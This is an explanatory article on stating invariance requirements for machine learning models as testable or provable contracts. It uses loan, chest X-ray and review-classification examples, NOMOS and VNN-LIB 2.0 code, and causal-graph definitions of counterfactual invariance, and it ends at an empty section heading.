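# Invariance requirements as checkable contracts for machine learning models

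## What an invariance requirement is and why accuracy does not secure it

An invariance requirement is a demand that a machine learning model's output stay the same, or nearly so, when a named part of its input changes. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Each application includes the applicant's income and the channel through which it arrived (the bank's own app, a branch or an outside broker). The bank wants the model to use income and ignore the channel, so that two applications that differ only in channel get the same decision. The usual way of building and testing such a model does not ensure this.

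A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input and returns an output such as a decision, a category or a score. The pieces of the input are its features, such as income and channel for a loan, pixels for an image, or words for a text. Developers train the model on examples for which they know the right output, called the label. For past loans, the label records whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs as close as possible to the labels in this training set. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of training. They usually make both sets by splitting one collection at random, so accidental patterns in the training set also appear in the test set.

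Suppose during the years the bank's records cover, its main broker worked in a town whose largest employer was closing. Broker applicants then defaulted more often than other people on the same income, for a reason unrelated to brokers. The channel is an irrelevant feature, meaning that the bank says it should not affect the output. Its link with default is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between an irrelevant feature and the label that a model can exploit in training. A model that exploits it has learned what researchers call a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review article, distinguishes the correlation from the shortcut, since a correlation can exist in the data without the model using it.

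### Why training leaves the requirement open

In the bank's records, the channel helps to predict default. A model that adds some risk to every broker application therefore fits those records better than a model that uses income alone. It also scores better on the test set, which comes from the same records, so accuracy favours the model that violates the requirement. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, meaning that the predictor with the best score has to include the spurious feature. It cites a classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, in which case a model that ignored it would have scored worse. But the classifier was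 meant for patients whose lesions nobody had marked yet.

Most of their paper concerns a failure that is harder to notice, because a model that uses the shortcut is about as accurate as one that doesn't. If the bank's records instead showed nearly all broker applicants earning under 30,000 dollars and nearly everyone else earning more, the rules "decline incomes under 30,000" and "decline brokers" would agree on almost every record in both the training and test sets. An application from a broker's client who earns 60,000 dollars would distinguish the two rules, but the records would contain hardly any such applications.

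Let R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] be the average loss of a model f over the distribution that produced the training data, where X is an input, Y is its label, and ℓ measures error. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models whose R(f) is about equally close to the lowest attainable. If those models use different features, which one the procedure returns depends on factors unrelated to the invariance requirement, such as the random seed that sets the initial parameters.

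"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports how much models that perform about equally well on test data can differ on other data. One experiment used 1,000 predictors of eye pressure built from genetic data in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a predictor can use any one of a cluster, and each of the 1,000 used a different selection. They performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British", and a predictor's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (Spearman correlation 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Another experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained identically except for the random seed. All 50 scored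 near 75.9 percent accuracy on the usual test set, with a spread of 0.11 points, but their performance differed on images unlike the training data.

More records from the same years would not help the bank, since those too would lack well-paid broker clients. But if the problem is underspecification, the bank may be able to meet the requirement without losing accuracy, because a model that ignores the channel is already among the equally good ones and the bank only needs a way to select it. If the conflict is structural, the bank has to accept a lower score on its own test set.

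### Chest X-rays and hospital marks

The best-known cases come from radiology. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. The researchers trained convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition, and scored them by AUC. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

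A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave 0.861 on the two-hospital test. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, so much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

A drop in performance at a new hospital can have other causes, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well supported, but the fall is less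 certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the field of view to mark left and right. But most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut. Later papers, including *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), cite the study as an example of models that diagnosed pneumonia from hospital tags, but its evidence about tags is indirect because it comes from the network trained to identify the hospital.

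DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested the marks directly in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021). Early COVID-19 classifiers had learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another. The team recreated this setup with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in publications and other web sources, and negative images from the NIH collection. Any systematic difference between the sources then matched the label perfectly, which Janizek calls "worst-case confounding" in an account by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. The team built hundreds of variants because the published papers gave directions for making a model, and randomness in training means the same directions can produce different models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models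 that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

On images from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The team then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size changed the output as much. The test used only one pair of images, but it shows dependence on the marker far more directly than a drop in accuracy does. According to the paper, tests at outside hospitals can't be relied on either, because some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, also work there.

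A different shortcut turned up in the diagnosis of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so images that show a drain tend to have a positive label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on NIH images reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. It did worse on patients without a drain, who often have not been diagnosed yet. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) take this result as their starting point in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*.

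Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both X-rays and written reports, by fitting simple classifiers to its image component. The classifiers scored 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the older networks. However, when the researchers checked five images by eye, they found drains in three that were labeled "no drain". Such labeling errors make the comparison less reliable, so the result is only suggestive.

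In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an image network whose "attention heads" weight different parts of the picture. One of the 144 heads focused on text in the corner of the image in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, and it still did so in 121 of those 123 after the whole network was retrained on X-rays. Switching the head off in a diagnostic classifier changed 10 of 200 diagnoses, and the changes were no more frequent on images where the head had focused on text than on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. The result is equally consistent with the head having little effect on the diagnosis, and the head already focused on text when the network had been trained on ordinary photographs. The study therefore establishes that the head attends to the text, but not that the diagnoses depend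 on it. The swap that DeGrave and colleagues performed would settle the question by changing only the text and comparing the diagnoses.

### The requirement as a contract

Software engineers use contracts to state requirements that a test can refute. A contract for a piece of a program states what the caller guarantees about the input, called the precondition, and what the program guarantees about the output in return, called the postcondition. For a square-root routine, the caller guarantees a non-negative number, and the routine guarantees a result whose square equals that number up to a small rounding error. The caller is at fault if the routine crashes when given −4, but the routine is at fault if it returns 4 when given 9.

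The bank's requirement fits this form, except that it speaks about two applications at once. The precondition is that both are complete, valid applications and differ only in the channel. The postcondition is that the model returns the same decision for both. If the incomes differ as well, whoever ran the check broke the precondition, and a difference in the decisions is no evidence against the model. If a valid pair gets different decisions, the model is at fault and the pair is a counterexample that anyone can run again. (Languages for writing such contracts so that a computer can process them come later.)

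D'Amour and colleagues, following earlier work by Jacovi and colleagues, also use "contract" to mean an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a specifically designed test can falsify. On their account, ordinary testing already checks one contract, about average performance on future data from the same distribution as the training data. The bank's contract is about individual pairs, including pairs that the training distribution would almost never produce.

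The bank can check the requirement without labels, that is, without knowing whether applicants would repay. It copies an application, changes "app" to "broker", runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. This is a large practical advantage for loans, since the label takes years to arrive and never arrives for declined applicants. The bank can also write applications that its records lack, such as one from the broker's client on 60,000 dollars, for which the two rules give different outputs. D'Amour and colleagues call checks on such matched inputs contrastive evaluations.

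The two outputs can agree and still be wrong. A model that approves everybody satisfies the contract, so the bank still needs its accuracy test. Someone also has to decide whether the channel should matter, because the check assumes that it should not. Causal definitions of irrelevance exist for this question.

### DeepMind's three approaches

In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind research post, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) define a specification as a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs, and a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. Their main example is the invariance requirement that noise too faint to see should not change an image classifier's output. They show that changing each pixel of a picture of a sloth by at most 0.0078 can turn a confident "sloth" into a confident "race car". They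 divide work on a written specification into adversarial testing, which searches for the inputs on which the model does worst; robust learning, which builds the specification into training; and formal verification, which tries to prove that no violation exists.

Adversarial testing can show that a model violates its specification by finding a single counterexample. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the model meets the specification, and its value depends on the strength of the search. Kohli and colleagues point to models that looked robust under weak attacks but whose accuracy fell to essentially zero under stronger ones. Robust learning makes violations rarer or smaller, but it does not show that the finished model has the desired property, which someone still has to test or prove. Formal verification can prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set, including untested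 ones. The method that Kohli and colleagues describe is sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs are valid but it can fail to prove a property that holds. In 2019 such methods did not scale easily to large networks. A proof also covers only the specified property, so a classifier proven robust to faint pixel noise could still change its diagnosis when the left-right marker changes.

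## Writing the requirement as a contract

Under the bank's contract, two valid applications that differ only in channel must get the same decision. This leaves open which applications are valid, whether the risk score behind the decision may differ, and how many applications the contract covers. Whoever writes the contract has to make five choices, and the same model can meet the requirement under some choices and violate it under others. Suppose the model returns a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank declines anyone who scores above 0.20.

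| Choice | One way for the bank to settle it |
|---|---|
| Input domain | Complete applications with an income from 0 to 500,000 dollars |
| Allowed change | The channel takes any of its three values and every other field stays as it is |
| Relation between outputs | The risk scores are equal |
| Tolerance | A gap of up to 0.01 counts as equal |
| Quantifier | The relation holds for one given application, for every application in the domain, or for at least 99 percent of applications |

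If the domain is too wide, a check will find useless counterexamples, such as an application with a negative income, but a domain that is too narrow leaves out people who will really apply. The allowed change can also produce applications that no customer could submit. For example, if the form also has a field for the broker's fee, changing only the channel can produce an application through the bank's own app that includes a broker's fee.

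The relation and the tolerance have to match how the bank uses the output. Scores of 0.195 and 0.204 are within the tolerance, yet the bank approves one application and declines the other. Scores of 0.02 and 0.18 both lead to approval, but the gap matters if the bank also uses the score to set the interest rate. Small gaps can also add up, so a contract with a tolerance has to compare every pair of channels. If the app and branch scores differ by 0.01 and the branch and broker scores by another 0.01, the app and broker scores may differ by 0.02.

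### One application, all applications or most applications

Let f(x) be the score of application x, let x[c] be a copy of x with the channel set to c, and let D be the input domain. The three quantified forms are:

- Local: for one given application x₀, |f(x₀[c]) − f(x₀[c′])| ≤ 0.01 for all channels c and c′.
- Global: for every x in D, |f(x[c]) − f(x[c′])| ≤ 0.01 for all channels c and c′.
- Probabilistic: if x is a random application from a distribution P, the probability that |f(x[c]) − f(x[c′])| ≤ 0.01 for all channels c and c′ is at least 0.99.

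A local contract can also allow small changes to other fields, such as up to 1,000 dollars of income.

Suppose the model adds 0.05 to the risk of broker applications with incomes above 200,000 dollars and otherwise ignores the channel. The local contract holds for an applicant who earns 40,000 dollars, but the global contract fails, and any application with an income of 250,000 dollars is a counterexample. If 0.4 percent of applicants earn more than 200,000 dollars, the probabilistic contract holds because the scores agree for 99.6 percent of applications. It would stop holding if the bank started advertising to wealthy customers and their share rose to 5 percent, even though the model had not changed. The probabilistic contract also guarantees nothing for the applicant who earns 250,000 dollars.

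Some published results don't fit a single form of contract. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verification tool that tries to prove that a credit or loan model's prediction stays the same when a sensitive attribute changes. The tool covers continuous regions of inputs and reports the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds. A share of 95 percent would mean that 95 percent of the local proofs succeeded, which would not establish the global contract. It would support a probabilistic contract only if the inputs were a random sample from the distribution specified in the contract.

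### Why one run cannot violate the requirement

Suppose the model gives one broker application a score of 0.30. A model that ignores the channel and gives everybody 0.30 would have produced the same run, so this run alone can't show a violation. The same argument works for any input and any output, so the bank can find a violation only by comparing two runs. This makes invariance a 2-safety property, which is one case of a k-safety property, where a violation may take k runs to show. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such properties with the rule that a bank should deny a loan to a person with no income, which a single run can violate.

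The bank can simplify the local form by running the model once on x₀, recording that it approved the application, and then requiring approval for each copy with a different channel. Each later run can then violate the contract by itself, because its decision is compared with the recorded one. The global form can't be simplified this way, since x can be any application in the domain and there is no single decision to record in advance.

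A single bad pair refutes the global contract and the local contract for that application. The probabilistic contract permits up to 1 percent of applications to fail, so evidence against it has to be statistical.

### Equivariance and monotonicity

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) define invariance formally in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, while trying to adapt ISO 26262, a car safety standard, to machine learning. The standard assumes that engineers can completely specify what software must do, but nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask developers for the strongest partial specification they can write. Its basic form is a precondition and a postcondition on one run. They treat invariance separately because it can add constraints that such a postcondition does not cover.

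Their definition starts from a broader property, equivariance. Let g be a function that changes an input and g′ a function that changes an output. The model F is equivariant under this pair if, for every input I,

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)).

In their example, a program lowers the resolution of an image, and rotating its input 90 degrees clockwise should rotate its output the same way. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the output unchanged, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, a pedestrian classifier should give the same answer when g shifts the image content one pixel to the right. For the bank, g sets the channel to a given value.

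The definition applies to every input and has no tolerance, so taken literally it can require too much. If moving any image one pixel to the right leaves the answer unchanged, then moving it two pixels does too, and so does moving it 500. By then the pedestrian may have left the frame, but the classifier must still report one. A usable contract needs a precondition that the pedestrian stays in view.

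Christakis and colleagues define a model as monotone in a feature if increasing the feature increases the prediction, for example if a higher income leads to a larger loan. Their contracts are weaker and require only that the output does not move in the wrong direction, so a model that ignores income would satisfy such a contract. Monotonicity is also a 2-safety property, and the bank may want its model to be monotone in income and invariant to channel.

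### The lending contract in NOMOS

Christakis and colleagues designed NOMOS, a language for writing k-safety contracts around ordinary Python code. A later version of the paper, *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2023), acknowledges earlier uses of k-safety properties to specify models and links to public code. The 30 contracts in the experiments are all one-directional, and none requires equal outputs. But the language includes an equality test, so it can express the bank's requirement. In the version below, feature 1 is income and feature 2 is the channel, coded 0 for the app, 1 for a branch and 2 for a broker. `predict` returns the decision.

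```
 1  input x1;
 2  var v1 := getFeat(x1, 1);
 3  var x2 := setFeat(x1, 2, 0);
 4  var x3 := setFeat(x1, 2, 1);
 5  var x4 := setFeat(x1, 2, 2);
 6  requires v1 <= 500000;
 7  output d2;
 8  output d3;
 9  output d4;
10  {
11    d2 = predict(x2)
12    d3 = predict(x3)
13    d4 = predict(x4)
14  }
15  ensures d2 == d3;
16  ensures d3 == d4;
```

Line 1 declares an input, which the testing program replaces with a real or generated application. Line 2 reads the application's income. Lines 3 to 5 make three copies that differ only in channel, which is the allowed change. The `requires` statement on line 6 is the precondition, and the program discards any application that violates it and draws another. Lines 7 to 9 name the outputs, and the Python code between the braces calls the model once for each copy. The `ensures` statements are the postcondition, and the program reports a bug if either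 is false.

This is still a 2-safety property, although the code runs the model three times, because any violation involves two copies with different decisions. Two `ensures` statements are enough, since if d2 equals d3 and d3 equals d4, then d2 equals d4. This doesn't work for scores compared within a tolerance, so the Python code can instead compute the largest gap among the three scores and record whether it is at most 0.01, and a single `ensures` statement can check the result.

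The contract covers every application that meets the precondition, although no line states this quantifier. The testing program tries only a limited number of these applications, so it can refute the contract but not prove it.

The paper uses the same format for quite different requirements. One contract is for models that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. It raises the number of felonies on a person's record and requires `d1 <= d2`, meaning that the predicted risk must not fall. Another is for a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. It plays ten games from one starting position and ten from an easier one, where the ground is lower, and requires at least as many wins from the easier start. Showing a violation can take all 20 games, so Christakis and colleagues call this requirement a 20-safety property.

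The spacecraft's engines behave randomly, so each pair of games uses the same random seed. Otherwise the easier start could lose through bad luck. Any model with random outputs has the same problem. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, treats the seed as part of the input, which makes every model deterministic. A contract can then require both runs to use the same seed.

### The same contract for a proof tool

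NOMOS accepts arbitrary Python, which suits testing because the program only has to run the code. Proof tools, called solvers, read a more restricted language. VNN-LIB is their common format and the one used in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for them. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, which is a poor fit for a property about two runs. Users worked around this by merging several networks into one file before the proof, but then the solver was checking a different file from the one in use. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a new version in which a query can declare two copies of the same network. After a line that gives the version number, the bank's query for app and broker applications could read:

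```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
(assert (>= A[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[0,0] 500000.0))
(assert (== A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (== C[0,1] 2.0))
(assert (or (> (- B[0,0] D[0,0]) 0.01)
            (> (- D[0,0] B[0,0]) 0.01)))
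```

The statement `equal-to` makes g a second copy of f. A and C are the two applications, and B and D are their scores. The first two assertions give the range of incomes, and the third makes the incomes equal. The next two set one channel to the app and the other to the broker. The last assertion is the violation, a difference of more than 0.01 between the scores.

Here the author describes a violation of the contract, whereas a NOMOS specification states what should hold. The solver looks for inputs that make all the assertions true. Any it finds are a counterexample, and if it proves that none exist, the contract holds for every income in the range. If the last assertion stated the desired relation instead, the solver would check only whether at least one pair of applications gets similar scores. The other two pairs of channels need their own queries, or a longer query that joins the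 cases with `or`.

Declaring the second network as a copy also lets the solver reuse results about one copy for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make proofs much more efficient. The new version also deals with rounding. Many solvers treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them, so a proof can be wrong about the network that runs. The type `float32` in the query requires the solver to account for this rounding. Someone writing a query who accepts the risk can use `real` instead.

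Solvers do not yet fully support the format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that every benchmark in the regular track had a version 2.0 specification and that the tools could handle most of these. They fell back on version 1.0 when a specification used constructs they did not support. The bank should therefore check that its solver supports `equal-to` before relying on a query like this one.

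VNN-LIB assertions consist of arithmetic comparisons joined by "and" and "or". They cannot contain Python code or express a statement about 99 percent of applications.

### Contracts that check incoming data

NOMOS and VNN-LIB let the bank examine a model before deploying it. *MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) proposes contracts for a model already in use. Its example is a model that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. One precondition is that incoming recordings follow the same distribution as the training data. A second model estimates whether they do, and the contract specifies a confidence threshold of 0.95 and a logged warning if the condition fails. Another precondition is that the data have the right format. If they don't, the process stops with an error. The postcondition is that the model's output probabilities sum to one. MLGuard would turn such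 a contract into a wrapper, which is code that surrounds the model and runs the checks. The paper is a four-page plan with no prototype or evaluation.

None of these sample conditions compares two runs, so the seizure model could satisfy them all and still depend on an irrelevant feature. They are relevant to the probabilistic lending contract, though, because it covers only applications from the distribution P. A check on incoming data could warn the bank that its applicants no longer resemble P, as in the case of the wealthy customers. The warning would be uncertain, because a program can only estimate whether data come from a given distribution.

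A wrapper could also check invariance directly. Salay and Czarnecki suggest comparing a model's outputs with its partial specification during operation and intervening when they conflict. The bank could run each new application through the model three times, once per channel, and send it to a loan officer if the decisions differ. This would enforce the local contract for each applicant but wouldn't establish anything about future applicants.

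### Trust as belief in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use contracts to explain trust in AI models. They start from a common definition of trust between people: A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and A accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. They argue that someone who trusts an AI model always believes it will fulfil some contract, and that people can't discuss this trust properly until they make the contract explicit.

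One of their examples is a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose an explanation shows that it is right more often about some groups of people than about others. Its accuracy has not changed, but a user can now anticipate when its answer will be correct. The user has gained trust in a contract about particular cases, which overall accuracy doesn't describe.

Different people can also rely on the same model under different contracts. The loan officer risks borrowers defaulting and so cares about accuracy. A broker's client risks an undeserved refusal and may care more about the channel contract. Evidence for one contract need not support the other. Jacovi and colleagues add that a contract includes its context. In the bank's contract, the context is the input domain.

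Jacovi and colleagues claim that all trust in AI is contractual, but this is hard to test because they also allow implicit contracts, and almost any expectation could count as one. Requiring an explicit contract is more useful in practice because it turns "can we trust this model?" into a question we can answer with evidence.

Shen takes up the idea of contractual trust but objects to starting from trust between people, since he regards a model as a tool with no moral agency. His contract has three parts: a distribution of data, a set of tasks that measure the model's behaviour on those data, and a function that decides whether the results count as success. The model's score on a contract is

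P(success on the contract | B),

where B is the available evidence about the model's behaviour, which he calls behavior certificates. For the bank, the data could be next year's applications, the task could measure how often the scores of the three copies differ by more than 0.01, and success could mean at most 1 percent of the time. The evidence might include tests on last year's applications, or a proof that covers part of the input domain.

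Shen's score is a person's degree of belief that the model will meet the probabilistic contract, while the 99 percent in that contract is the share of applications the model must treat correctly. The bank could be 80 percent confident that the model will treat at least 99 percent of applications correctly, and more testing could raise that confidence without changing the 99 percent requirement.

Shen requires each task to be something a computer can calculate from the model's behaviour. He concedes that some expectations, such as keeping to moral principles, are hard to express in that form. Some researchers therefore turn to interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Shen argues that people should keep trying to express their expectations as computable tasks.

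### When no exact change exists

The channel is an easy case because it has its own field. Suppose the bank also uses a model to sort written complaints by urgency and wants it to ignore the writer's tone. Tone has no separate field because it depends on word choice, punctuation and sentence length, which also convey the content. "You charged me twice, please correct this" and "You people charged me TWICE, sort it out NOW" report the same error, but the second may also indicate that the customer needs the money today.

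Without an exact function g for changing tone, the bank can't automatically check whether a pair meets the precondition. If the model gives the two complaints different outputs, its developers can argue that the content changed as well. The global form also loses its clear meaning, because nobody has defined the set of all pairs that differ only in tone.

Salay and Czarnecki call a similar obstacle the grounding problem. A rule could describe a pedestrian as something with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. The rule can be formal and still be impossible to check against an image, because "leg" and "head" are no easier to specify than "pedestrian". Similarly, "differs only in tone" depends on "has the same content", which the bank can't define completely either.

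One remedy is to replace the vague change with an exact one that comes close to it. NOMOS lets users add functions for a particular kind of data, such as `blur` for images and `wNoise`, which adds white noise to speech. To make a hotel review more negative, Christakis and colleagues used the fact that their data kept each guest's praise and complaints in separate sections. They added the complaints from one review to those of another and required that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. The operation is exact, but it may hardly make the review more negative if, for example, the added section reads "nothing to complain about". For complaints to the bank, a function could convert capitals to lower case and delete exclamation marks. A contract built on it would be easy to check, but it would cover only a small part of tone.

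Generative models can make broader changes. Salay and Czarnecki point to generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, as a way to add snow or rain to a street scene. If `addSnow` is such a network, then F(addSnow(I)) = F(I) is a precise contract for a pedestrian classifier F. VNN-LIB 2.0 can describe several connected networks, so a query could in principle include both `addSnow` and the classifier. A language model that rewrites complaints politely could be used to define a similar contract for tone.

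The precise contract then covers whatever changes the generator makes, which may not be the ones the bank had in mind. The network may add enough snow to hide the pedestrian, or the rewriter may drop the sentence about needing the money today. A proof would have the same limitation. Salay and Czarnecki also want people to be able to understand the limits of what a specification covers, which is hard with a large generator.

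People can fix part of the problem by reading the pairs. Suppose the bank rewrites 100 complaints and the model changes its urgency rating on five of them. If the rewriter alters the content in about 8 percent of cases, altered content could explain all five changes. Staff can read those five pairs and discard any in which the content changed. The remaining pairs are violations that the rewriter didn't cause. The 95 pairs with unchanged ratings need at least a spot check too, because a rewriter that barely alters the tone would let almost any model pass.

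## Deciding which features should not matter

The bank wants its urgency model to ignore the tone of a complaint, but a program that rewrites complaints politely may also remove content. The bank therefore needs a definition of "differs only in tone" that doesn't depend on a particular rewriter. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) provides one using causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would have happened if something had been different. Under this definition, two complaints differ only in tone if the second is what the customer who wrote the first would have written had her tone been different and all else equal.

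### Counterfactual invariance

Let Z be the attribute that the model should ignore and X the input. X(z) is the input we would have seen if Z had taken the value z, with everything that Z does not influence left as it was. Statisticians call X(z) a potential outcome. A customer who wrote angrily has two of them: X(angry), which is the complaint she sent, and X(calm), which she never wrote. Together they form a counterfactual pair. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

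f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z.

The definition has no tolerance and covers every input, apart from exceptions with probability zero.

In the previous section's loan contract, the copy x[c] changed only the channel field. X(c) also changes whatever the channel affects. This removes the impossible applications, such as one made through the app that includes a broker's fee. It also makes the requirement stricter. If brokers persuade their clients to ask for larger loans, the loan amount is larger in X(broker) than in X(app), and an invariant model must still treat the two alike. The bank may not want that, since larger loans can be harder to repay.

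Nobody observes both members of a counterfactual pair, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data. These consequences depend on the causal structure that generated the data.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It helps to work out which variables are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. A ⊥ B means that A and B are independent. A ⊥ B | C means that they are independent among cases with the same value of C, which statisticians call conditioning on C. Two variables can be associated through any route of arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point, according to these rules:

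- A chain, A → C → B, carries an association, and conditioning on C blocks it.
- A common cause, A ← C → B, also carries an association, and conditioning on C blocks it.
- A common effect, A → C ← B, carries no association until someone conditions on C or on something that C causes.

A confounder is a common cause of Z and the label Y. In an example from *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), reviews that mention pizza tend to be positive and reviews that mention sushi tend to be negative. Confounding can produce this pattern even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change what the reviewer thought of the meal.

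Selection can associate two variables that both affect whether an example is included in a dataset. Veitch and colleagues describe a collection that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating become associated in the collection. Anyone who uses the collection is conditioning on a common effect of genre and rating, because every film in it has passed the review filter.

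Veitch and colleagues use these graphs to divide the input into three parts:

- The Z-free part, which they write X_Z^⊥, is everything that Z does not affect.
- The Y-free part, X_Y^⊥, can be affected by Z but has no direct causal link with the label.
- The shared part, X_{Y∧Z}, has a causal link with both.

A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the Z-free part of the text. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a part exists whenever Z takes discrete values, such as genres. Nobody has to specify which words belong to which part.

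### What an invariant model looks like in the data

Their main theorem gives the independence that every invariant model must show. They call it a signature.

| Direction | Conditions | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| The input causes the label | Z and Y may have a common cause, but there is no selection on them | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The input causes the label | There may be selection on Z and Y, but they have no common cause and their association is "purely spurious" | f(X) ⊥ Z, given Y |
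| The label causes the input | Common causes and selection are both possible | f(X) ⊥ Z, given Y |

For the first case, suppose a shopping site predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the votes. The site wants the model to ignore sentiment Z, but changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. The review's topic could belong to the Z-free part, and its length to the shared part, since an enthusiastic customer may write a longer review that readers find more helpful. Product type could be a confounder if people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote more.

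Every route from the Z-free part to sentiment passes through the votes: Z-free part → votes ← shared part ← sentiment, and Z-free part → votes ← product type → sentiment. The votes are a common effect on both routes, so neither route creates an association between the Z-free part and sentiment. The Z-free part is therefore independent of sentiment, and the predictions of any model that uses only this part must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews.

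The label can also cause the input. Veitch and colleagues consider a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Genre should not matter, yet replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", known for romances, changes the prediction. Fans of romantic comedies may also give higher ratings to all films than horror fans do. The type of fan then affects both rating and genre, which opens the route Z-free part ← rating ← type of fan → genre. Conditioning on the rating blocks this route. The route through the shared part is already blocked because that part is a common effect of rating and genre. An invariant model's predictions must therefore be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

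The choice of signature matters because an invariant model can fail the wrong test. Suppose 80 percent of romantic comedy reviews are positive, but only 40 percent of horror reviews are. An invariant model labels 90 percent of positive reviews and 10 percent of negative reviews as positive, whatever the genre. It therefore predicts "positive" for 74 percent of romantic comedy reviews (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 42 percent of horror reviews. Given the rating, its predictions are independent of genre, as the theorem requires. Someone who checked for f(X) ⊥ Z instead would wrongly conclude that the model uses genre.

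The remaining case in the table needs more assumptions because selection opens a new route. If a review enters the data only when its votes and sentiment pass some filter, the route is Z-free part → votes → filter ← sentiment. Conditioning on the votes blocks it, but also opens the two routes that were closed before. Veitch and colleagues therefore assume that there is no confounder, which removes one of those routes. They also assume that the association is purely spurious, meaning

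Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z.

Once we know the Z-free part and the sentiment, the rest of the text provides no further information about the votes. This removes the route through the shared part. If the text causes the votes and there is both confounding and selection, the theorem provides no signature.

Developers can add a penalty to training that pushes a model towards the right signature, as the section on training with recorded attributes explains.

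### Why the signature is not enough

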